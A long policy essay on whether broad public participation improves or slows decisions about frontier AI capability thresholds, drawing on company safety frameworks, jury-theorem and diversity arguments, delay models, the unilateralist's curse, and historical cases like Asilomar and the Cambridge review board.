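# Does broad public participation slow or improve decisions about dangerous capability thresholds?

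## Capability thresholds, public participation and the claim that safety needs both

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, or in some other technology, that triggers extra safeguards, a pause or a ban. Companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) use these thresholds to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, or even to keep training, without more protection. At present, a company executive usually chooses the level, determines whether a model has reached it and decides what happens next.

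Public participation covers any process by which people who are neither officials nor appointed experts influence a decision, from a written comment to a binding vote. Its supporters argue that a limit on catastrophic risk is safer when the people who would suffer the catastrophe help set it. Its critics reply that wide consultation takes months, which may be too long when a danger is developing quickly, and that it spreads information that ought to stay secret and gives technical questions to people who have not studied them. A late or lax decision could allow irreversible harm, while a needlessly strict one could hold back medicines and scientific work. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear power, dangerous biology, epidemics and nuclear weapons long before 2026, when it became a political dispute over who sets the pace of AI.

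### Risk thresholds, capability thresholds and red lines

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A risk threshold is a limit on that combination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An AI developer could write its limit in the same form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative limit of less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage.

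A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

A model's capabilities are only a rough guide to its risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capability tests are more reliable than estimates of risk, which suffer from a lack of data on AI accidents. They suggest that a company first set a risk threshold, then use it to help set the capability threshold. The amount of computation used in training is a cruder measure. The EU AI Act classes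 models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing "systemic risk", and this threshold works as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

A red line is a capability or use that people consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards. For example, the EU AI Act bans social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character, when it brings them unjustified or unrelated disadvantage, and no safeguard makes it lawful. By contrast, a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may often go ahead once the right protections are in place.

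### The five steps of a threshold decision

Setting a capability threshold involves several decisions that require different knowledge and different amounts of time. One example is a threshold for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

1. **Set the tolerable risk.** Someone decides how much additional danger is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. A company that releases a model might, in an example from Koessler and colleagues, be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires such a weapon.
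2. **Turn it into a measurable threshold.** Analysts trace the paths from a model's abilities to the harm (devising an agent, acquiring it, producing it in quantity, releasing it) and look for the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit.
3. **Test whether the model has crossed it.** Evaluators set the model tasks, or compare how far people get with its help and without it. Because a test can miss abilities that a determined user would draw out, a careful tester leaves a safety margin.
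4. **Choose the response.** The options include filters on the model's answers, tighter security against theft, a delayed release, a pause in training and the withdrawal of a model already in use.
5. **Review afterwards.** Someone checks whether the safeguards worked and whether the threshold was in the right place.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides the standard risk management process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. This division separates the choice of a tolerable level of risk from the technical work that follows, and frontier AI differs most from older industries in how that choice is made. In aviation, a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas frontier AI companies set their own tolerable level of risk, mostly only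 by implication.

None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had stated a tolerable risk as a severity combined with a probability. Some had quantified only severity. xAI named more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI named thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither had made clear how likely an outcome of that size could be before the company would stop. Companies therefore largely skip the first step and start at the second.

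Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and the automation of research is plausibly one of the reasons. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy that contains this threshold. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors.

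Company staff also do most of the testing, with some help from outside evaluators, and company leaders choose the response. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose the same danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and requires safeguards before release. "Critical" capability could open new routes and requires safeguards during development as well. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it makes its own "explicit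 determinations of risk acceptability".

Outsiders take part mainly by reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic has committed to an outside review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Its trust can also request a review. The reviewers are experts, and they receive the report after executives have approved it, though Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

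Legislatures and regulators have so far built on these company rules more than replaced them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to the company frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, which gives legal force to limits the companies wrote themselves. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, goes somewhat further. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its safety chapter, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers who follow the code still choose how much risk they will accept, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must express it in measurable tiers in advance, so that they cannot loosen the limit when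 a release is near.

Anthropic regards self-regulation as second best. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in the February 2026 version, arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The company now writes that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. This is an argument for regulators or independent auditors, but it leaves open whether the wider public should have any say.

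### What the companies have done about consultation

Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each company's framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall marks ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. One criterion was whether developers consult the public about their risk tolerance or seek guidance on it from regulators. To score well, a company needed a structured process for public input and stated conditions under which a regulator's input is required.

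Google DeepMind scored 10%, while Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere all scored 0%. Google DeepMind earned its 10% for drawing on research and on information from industry forums, not for involving the public.

The study covers only published frameworks, so a company that consulted people without writing it into its framework would still score zero. Anthropic's score is based on its policy before the February 2026 rewrite. The frameworks are new, but that does little to excuse the scores on consultation. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% on whether the board has a committee overseeing risk decisions, so companies have adopted established practices where they chose to. There was, however, no good example of consultation for them to copy.

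Companies cannot claim that nobody has suggested public participation. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and mention public consultation as a way to widen the process. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's association, recommends a discussion among "stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle" before anyone sets risk thresholds. It is unclear whether that phrase includes citizens or only developers and their customers.

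### Forms of participation

Public participation can mean anything from answering a pollster to making law. The main forms differ in how many people take part and how much power they hold.

| Form | Who takes part | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | Usually a sample of one or two thousand people, who answer without preparation | None; decision-makers may ignore the result |
| Written comment | Anyone who responds, often organised groups | Officials read the comments and may have to answer them, but need not follow them |
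| Citizens' assembly | Typically 50 to 200 residents, drawn by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate | Recommendations, usually advisory |
| Referendum | Every voter who turns out | Can be binding, normally on a single yes-or-no question |
| Elected legislature | A few hundred representatives, whom millions elect | Can make binding law, create regulators and fund them |

Forms of participation that involve more people do not necessarily give them more power. A citizens' assembly gives a few people a great deal of information but little authority, while a referendum gives millions of people authority without ensuring that they have studied the question. Polling firms have surveyed people about what risk they accept in a matter of days, but an assembly commonly needs several weekends spread over months, and a referendum needs a campaign. Because legislators are officials, the public participates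 in their decisions by electing them and putting pressure on them between elections. Legislators can pass an emergency law in a day or leave a bill waiting for years.

### The trilemma

A well-known statement of the claim that safety and participation support each other comes from a founding document of the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops new ways of governing technology. It describes a "transformative technology trilemma" among three goals: progress (more capable technology), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). According to the document, the rival camps in technology policy each assume that one goal must be sacrificed, and each fails in a characteristic way.

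"Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress. Private firms develop whatever investors will fund, and the public takes part as consumers and shareholders. This brings investment and decentralised choice, but risks multiply with little public oversight, as when start-ups use gene-editing tools to alter pathogens.

"Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety. A few trusted bodies control the dangerous technology and watch everybody else. The Collective Intelligence Project's examples are China's response to Covid and the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could be so destructive that only drastic surveillance would prevent disaster. The Project grants that such a system may make it easier to coordinate a pandemic response. But it argues that autocracy is unjust, that central planners struggle to gather information scattered across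 a society, and that people may stop obeying. As evidence for the last point, it cites the protests against China's zero-Covid policy and the policy's sudden reversal.

In "shared stagnation," participation comes at the expense of progress. Communities keep control and safeguards against harm, but they forgo useful technology, such as nuclear power and new medicines, and undervalue large-scale coordination.

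The Collective Intelligence Project argues that nobody has to choose among these, and proposes a fourth path that combines better methods for collecting people's values with new institutions for acting on them. Roughly, the argument for joining participation to safety is that a small group with narrow assumptions makes the early decisions about a powerful technology, while the effects reach vast numbers of people. Those people know things about their own lives and priorities that the small group does not, and they are more likely to keep to limits they helped set. Safety measures made without their participation would therefore be less well targeted and less likely to last. This is a hypothesis from an organisation whose business is participation, and it admits that there is too little data to show how well many of its favoured methods work in different settings.

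The same document attributes the opposing claim to authoritarian technocracy, which assumes that involving the public is too dangerous, too slow, too hard to coordinate or likely to make decisions worse. People who reject authoritarianism could also find this plausible. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an assembly that began work on the first might have reported on rules no longer in force. The need for secrecy also makes participation difficult. To judge whether a biological threshold is in the right place, people would want to know which steps towards a weapon a model makes easier, but attackers would want to know this too. Such knowledge is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable or cause harm, and Anthropic reserves the right to remove material of this kind from its public reports. Ordinary citizens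 also start without companies' knowledge of what their models can do or governments' intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues stress that even specialists cannot yet estimate AI risk reliably, partly because this information is divided between companies and governments.

These objections apply more strongly to some of the five steps than to others. Secrecy matters most when evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, and speed matters most after a test is positive. Deciding how much risk to tolerate requires judgements about the value of a human life, the claims of future generations and how cautious to be when nobody knows the odds. A laboratory's staff have no special expertise in those judgements.

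## When more deliberation is worth the wait

Consulting more people makes sense if the improvement in the decision outweighs the harm from the delay. Large groups are often more accurate than small ones, but only under conditions that public debate may not meet. The harm from waiting a month varies even more, from almost none to a catastrophe.

### Why a crowd can be more accurate than its members

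In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published what is now known as the jury theorem. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under those conditions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

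Suppose each person is right 60% of the time. A majority of 11 such people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Even if each person is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time. This effect, described by the Condorcet jury theorem, also works in reverse. If each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is almost always wrong, and enlarging the group makes an error even more likely. According to *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), nobody should assume, without some evidence, that voters are competent enough for the theorem to apply.

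Newcomers may also know less than the existing decision-makers. If three experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Adding two citizens who are each right 55% of the time lowers that to 85%. Yet about 160 such citizens, voting without the experts, would match the original three, and a majority of a thousand would almost never be wrong. Adding one or two citizens to an expert panel could therefore make its votes less accurate, while a large assembly could be more accurate than the panel if its members' errors are independent.

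The jury theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a question of fact, but how much risk to tolerate is a question of values, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. The theorem therefore best fits the technical steps of a threshold decision, where ordinary citizens have the least training. The main reason to consult them on tolerable risk has to be their right to a say in the dangers they face.

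### Mistakes that everyone shares

People's errors are rarely independent, because voters see the same evidence, use the same concepts and trust the same authorities. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other's votes, but one misleading report can still lead them all to the same mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that voters share evidence that is sound 70% of the time and misleading 30% of the time. Each voter is right 80% of the time when the evidence is sound, but only 20% of the time when it is misleading. A majority of 11 will be right 69.5% of the time, and a majority of a million 70% of the time, because adding voters cannot correct evidence that misleads most of them. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar ceiling when many people follow one opinion leader or advertising campaign, since their vote largely reproduces that source's judgement.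 Shared sources can even reverse Condorcet's result, according to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025).

This is a serious problem for decisions about AI, because developers supply much of the evidence about their own models. A hundred citizens who hear only from the developer are likely to repeat its mistakes. In the example above, if an independent laboratory raised the chance of sound evidence from 70% to 80%, the group's accuracy would rise by about ten percentage points, far more than any number of extra voters could add.

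Discussion gives people more sources in common, which makes their votes less independent, but it also gives each person more information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation usually improves individual judgement, though groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. *More, better or different?* (2024) adds that people can become more competent between the announcement of a vote and the vote itself. If they use that time to learn, a delay can improve a decision even when the number of voters stays the same.

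### Diversity and ability

Another argument for participation is that people who think differently can solve problems that a group of similar experts can't. The best-known support is a simulation that Hong and Page (2004) described in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Simple computer programs searched a circle of 2,000 points for the one with the highest value. Each program had three step lengths, between 1 and 20, and moved forward whenever a step led to a higher value. A group of ten programs drawn at random did better than a group of the ten that scored best alone. Hong and Page's explanation is that the best performers tend to resemble each other, so they get stuck in the same places.

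Political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) applied this idea to democracy in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*. She argues that how well a group reasons depends more on its members' cognitive diversity than on their individual ability, so governments should give citizens a larger part in decisions. She developed the argument in her book *Democratic Reason*.

Mathematicians have attacked the result this argument relies on. Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain their simulation, but in 2014 Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem nearly restates its own assumptions. The theorem compares a group containing every available type of problem solver with a group of identical copies of the best one. Its assumptions guarantee that the first group always finds the answer and the second sometimes fails. Thompson also repeated the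 simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve searches.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four possible solutions, A to D, where D is the best. One solver can improve A to B and C to D. Another can only improve B to C. Starting from A, any number of copies of the first solver will stop at B, but the two different solvers together reach D. Romaniega argues that the second solver helps because it has an ability the first lacks. The Hong-Page theorem also assumes that nobody makes a solution worse and that everyone ranks the solutions in the same order, but people who disagree about how much risk to accept rank them differently.

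These criticisms weaken the proof more than the idea. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicate the models and accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but find that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Experiments give a better indication. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and ability mattered more for hard technical problems. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups can also do worse on complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate. A varied public group is therefore more likely to help by noticing a harm that specialists overlooked than by running a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

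### A simple model of the wait

Deliberative delay is the time added to a decision so that more people can consider it. The illustrative model below uses invented numbers to compare the benefits and drawbacks of such a delay.

Suppose the chance of a wrong decision falls as people learn, quickly at first and then more slowly:

e(T) = e₁ + (e₀ − e₁) exp(−T/k)

Here T is the number of days spent deliberating, and e₀ is the chance of error with no deliberation. The chance of error never falls below e₁, because some evidence stays misleading or missing however long people talk. The group makes about 63% of its total possible improvement in the first k days, so a larger k means slower learning.

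A wrong decision costs S. Each day of waiting also carries a probability h of a loss L, so the total expected cost is S × e(T) + h × L × T. Another day is worth waiting for as long as it reduces the expected cost of error by more than hL. The best wait comes at the point where the two are equal:

T* = k ln[(e₀ − e₁)S / (k h L)]

If the logarithm is negative, the best wait is zero.

Suppose deliberation reduces the chance of error from 30% towards 10%, with k at 30 days, and a wrong decision and a loss during the wait are equally bad (S = L). If the danger is 0.1% a day, the best wait is about 57 days, which reduces the chance of error to 13% and the total expected harm from 30% of S to about 19%. Waiting more than about 200 days would be worse than deciding at once. If the danger is 1% a day, the group should decide immediately, because ten days of discussion would reduce the chance of error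 by less than six percentage points while adding about ten percentage points to the risk of loss.

| Change to the example | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None (h = 0.1% a day) | 57 days |
| Danger of 1% a day | 0 days |
| Fast learning (k = 5 days) | 18 days |
| Slow learning (k = 150 days) | 43 days |
| Deliberation only reduces error to 25% | 15 days |
| A wrong decision is ten times as costly as a loss during the wait | 126 days |

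The best wait is shorter when people learn very quickly, because they soon know enough, and when they learn very slowly, because each day teaches them little. An organiser can therefore make participation more worthwhile by speeding up learning, for instance by preparing the evidence and recruiting citizens before a decision is due. The model's main weakness is that it assumes the daily danger is constant. In an epidemic the danger can grow every day, which makes an early decision more valuable.

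### What happens in the meantime

The harm from each day of waiting depends on the default, meaning what happens until a decision is made. If the activity continues, people remain exposed to its dangers. If it stays stopped, people lose its benefits, and a country or company may lose its lead over a rival. The default also affects who gains from delay. A company has much more reason to hurry a consultation along if it can't sell its product until it gets permission.

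In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an unusually strong argument that pausing AI development by default is harmful. He considers AI that far exceeds human ability and could cure disease and ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and anyone who dies during a pause gets no benefit from such AI. If success would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching at once would lengthen the average life even if the risk of killing everyone were just below 97%. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years.

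These figures depend heavily on counting only people who are already alive. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only these people is correct. Including future generations would generally justify more patience, because they would lose everything to extinction but little to a delay.

Whose losses a government counts also affects when it would launch an AGI system. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder advises waiting while safety improves faster than other dangers accumulate. If the risk from the new system falls by 10% a year and humanity faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch under the model is when the system's risk has fallen to about 1%. A government that mainly fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk, so it would launch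 while the system was more dangerous. Giving a vote to people outside that government could therefore lengthen the best wait, even without new evidence about safety.

Stopping an activity may remove only part of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes "state hazard", the danger each month from AI models already in use, from "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a stronger model. Halting development removes the step hazard during the halt, but the state hazard continues.

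Gan also accounts for rivals by limiting the total delay to 12 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan then asks how much safety research a developer could do in that time. In his main scenario, research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous to meet a monthly limit on risk. A developer that first spends the delay on safety research could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if that research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. The starting figures are the forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. By the same reasoning, a pause for public deliberation is worthwhile only if people use it to reduce the danger or learn something that could change the decision.

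### Decisions that nobody can undo

The case for waiting is stronger when an action is irreversible. Economists use the term quasi-option value for what a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment until more information arrives. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who published it in 1974. Arrow and Fisher's example was the development of a wilderness. A government can build on preserved land later, but it cannot get the wilderness back after building.

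Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing permanent harm of 30. Going ahead now has an expected value of 2. If a year's research would reveal whether the technology is safe, the decision-maker could wait and proceed only if it is, which raises the expected value to 8. The wait is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 6. If people could easily reverse the harm, they would have much less reason to wait, since they could try the technology and withdraw it if it went wrong.

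Trying a technology is sometimes the only way to learn about it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose expansion nobody can reverse, and which people learn about both by using it and by letting time pass. The paper shows that a regulator who does not know what a company knows or wants can best protect society in the worst case by capping how fast the technology may grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. With such a cap, the regulator would not have to choose between full speed and a complete stop, and deliberation could continue while the technology spreads in small steps.

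Waiting can cause irreversible losses too. Patients can die before a treatment arrives, and a country that loses a technological lead may never regain it. Anyone who argues from irreversibility therefore has to compare the permanent losses from waiting with those from proceeding.

### The unilateralist's curse

Adding people to a decision can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on what power each of them receives. One danger arises when any member of the group can act alone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released about two dozen rabbits in Australia, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When several well-meaning people can each take an action, the person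 who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. The more people there are, the larger that overestimate is likely to be.

In their model, everyone estimates the value of an action with some random error. If the true value is negative, by an amount equal to the typical error, a single person wrongly judges the action to be good about 16% of the time. With four people who can each act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Extending the same arithmetic to five people shows how much the voting rule matters:

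| Rule for five people | A harmful action goes ahead | An equally beneficial action does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act alone | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring more people's consent makes a harmful action less likely, but it also gives more people a veto over good ones. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions. The effect depends on which action requires consent. If a company needs several bodies' approval to release a model, one cautious body can prevent a disaster. But one reckless body can block a pause if a government needs the same bodies' approval to order it.

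Majority voting works well in the model because it follows the middle opinion instead of the most extreme. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote, but they point out that limiting the vote to those able to act would bias it. People who thought a project was a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability to carry it out, so the remaining voters will tend to favour it. The same bias applies to frontier AI, since anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to build would not be running a company that builds it. A vote among the leading developers would leave out many of the people with the strongest doubts, even though the consequences would affect them too.

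One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the American position in Vietnam was hopeless, although most colleagues with the same access would probably have opposed the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little more defiance helped. Neither reply settles how often lone action has done good. But the historical record is a poor guide to actions that could kill millions, because a single failure could outweigh many successes.

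### Four questions for the cases

Whether a decision can wait for the public depends on four questions, which the cases in the following sections help to answer.

1. How fast does the harm grow? A dispute over nuclear waste can last for years without much added danger, whereas a president who receives warning of incoming missiles may have only minutes.
2. Can anyone undo the action? The answer must cover the consequences of waiting as well as those of going ahead.
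3. What is the default? A temporary halt can make a long consultation affordable, as long as the halt itself does little damage.
4. What must stay secret? Citizens cannot correct errors in evidence they are not allowed to see. But if they do see it, each of them gains the power to release it alone, and the unilateralist's curse applies to the very people whose votes were meant to make the decision safer.

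## What participation did to the quality and speed of past technology decisions

Most of the evidence on whether participation improves decisions comes from environmental policy. American agencies have consulted the public since the 1970s about dams, incinerators and the clean-up of nuclear weapons plants, and researchers have compared hundreds of these consultations. Most concerned local disputes over a single site. Evidence about new and possibly catastrophic technology comes from a few cases, and the closest precedent for frontier AI is the argument over genetic engineering in the 1970s.

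### Three reviews of environmental decisions

For *Democracy in Practice* (2002), Beierle and Cayford's team screened more than 1,800 published case studies and kept 239 American cases that described the participants, process and result in enough detail. Researchers scored each case on more than 100 features, usually as low, medium or high. To check consistency, pairs of researchers scored about a tenth of the cases separately until they agreed at least two-thirds of the time.

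Most of the consultations did well. In an earlier paper on the same cases, *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, Beierle and Cayford (2001) rated decision quality high in 68% of the cases they could judge and conflict resolution high in 61%. Participants learned a great deal in 77%. Trust in the agency was the weakest result, with 45% of cases scoring high and 41% low.

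Success depended heavily on the form of participation. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* reports that fewer than a quarter of public meetings and hearings were highly successful overall, compared with more than 90% of negotiations and mediations. The gap is smaller for the quality of the decision alone. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) gave high scores for quality to about half of the public meetings and to 38 of 47 negotiations.

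Public participation had different results at two toxic site clean-ups. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, the Environmental Protection Agency held public meetings with a tightly controlled agenda, and residents had little technical help. They contributed almost nothing to the plan, and the dispute continued. At Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, the Department of Energy asked a citizens' committee to reach agreement and gave it two years and outside consultants. The department later credited the committee with a plan that saved taxpayers more than $2 billion and was faster than the department's own plan would have been.

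Few of the people in these cases were untrained citizens. In roughly 40% of the cases with information on this point, most participants had significant technical knowledge, and Beierle considers the label "lay public" apt for only about 15%. The negotiations that scored best also tended to involve professional representatives of organised groups, who made little effort to consult anyone else. At least 36% of the negotiations and similar processes that resolved a conflict did so partly by leaving out difficult people or issues.

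Beierle and Cayford argue that a small group can reach a good agreement that the wider public then refuses to accept. In the early 1990s, the EPA brought oil companies, environmental groups and regulators together to write rules for cleaner petrol. They agreed on a plan that was probably cheaper than the agency's alternative, but nobody had consulted the drivers who would pay for it. When the rules took effect, angry motorists filled a hearing in Milwaukee.

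In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed the 239 cases along with experiments, other comparisons and practitioners' advice. Its panel concluded that participation usually improves decisions when organisers do it well. But it also warned that "in some circumstances, participation has done more harm than good," as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*.

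One of the panel's better comparisons covered 14 EPA rules, eight that the agency negotiated with the affected groups and six that it wrote in the usual way. Participants rated the negotiated rules higher on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the science, yet opponents challenged both kinds in court equally often. Another covered 20 American estuaries with a participatory planning programme and 10 without. People in the programme reported more trust and more effective policies, but they cooperated less in practice.

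The panel found no single best format, but the National Academies' *Practice* chapter lists features that successful processes shared. These processes included everyone with a stake in the decision, let participants help define the problem and design the process, were transparent, and encouraged honest discussion. Beierle and Cayford add that participants must be motivated and that the agency must respond to what they say.

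*Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019) describes a more carefully coded database of 307 cases from 22 Western democracies, drawn at random from 639 usable ones. Three trained readers scored every case independently, rating each decision from −4 to 4, where 0 meant business as usual and 4 meant the best environmental result achievable with the knowledge of the time.

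In the team's 2023 analysis of 305 of these cases, participants' power to shape the decision was the most stable predictor of a strong environmental decision. Intensive communication went with stronger conservation measures, but not with stronger protection of human health. Participants' own views about the environment also mattered a great deal, so the effect of participation depends partly on who takes part. The effect was modest. In the 2019 analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in participants' power went with an improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the decision.

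Longer participation processes did not lead to stronger environmental decisions, though they did help participants build knowledge and skills. Structured methods, such as professional facilitation and systematic ways of collecting what people know, were better predictors of whether new knowledge reached the final decision. An agency that wants better decisions from public participation should therefore work on organising the discussion before it extends the timetable.

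### What the case records leave out

None of these reviewers could observe what officials would have decided without the public. Beierle's readers usually compared the result with an alternative that the participants or the case study's author considered likely. They could judge cost-effectiveness in only 18 of the 239 cases. Where participants had only supplied information or ideas, the readers assumed that some contribution was better than none, which is close to assuming that participation improves decisions.

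Agencies also choose when to consult. An agency that wants a strong environmental result may be more willing to involve the public, and would have produced a strong result anyway. The European team tested for this in a conference paper, *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?* (Jager, Challies and colleagues). Most of the correlations between participation and good outcomes largely disappeared once the team accounted for the agency's own goals. The effect of giving participants real power remained, as it did when the 2023 analysis applied the same test.

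Success stories may be more likely to be published, and the National Academies panel warned that researchers who study participation tend to favour it. Beierle tested for this bias by comparing 118 cases whose authors had a possible motive to overstate success with 87 whose authors did not. The first group looked only slightly more successful, and the difference could have been due to chance. This eases the concern about authors' motives, but the comparison can't account for failures that nobody wrote up.

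Many of the scores also depend on participants' opinions of a process they had just spent months on, and people who enjoyed the meetings may rate the science more highly too. The European measure avoids this problem, but it treats stricter decisions as better, and a capability threshold can be too strict. The reviews are therefore good evidence that well-run participation seldom makes a decision worse, and weaker evidence that it improves one. They provide little evidence about speed because they did not compare how long similar decisions took with and without the public.

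### The scientists' moratorium

In July 1974, eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium carrying a new toxin, resistance to antibiotics or genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines and called for an international meeting.

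The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 people attended, almost all of them scientists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. They agreed to end the general halt, match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated danger, and postpone the most hazardous work. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

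The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one for the most dangerous work. The experts took 23 months to get from Berg's letter to these rules, with almost no participation by ordinary citizens. They spent much of that time on technical questions that nobody could yet answer, such as whether a weakened laboratory bacterium could survive in the human gut.

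### The lay board in Cambridge

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held the first of two crowded hearings about Harvard University's plan to build a P3 laboratory. At the second, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less dangerous research continued. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it on what to do next.

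Some people urged the city manager to fill the board with supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. The manager feared this would set the members against each other, and instead chose residents with no stake in the research. The nine people chosen included an infectious-disease doctor and a public health nurse. The chair, Daniel Hayes, ran a heating-oil business.

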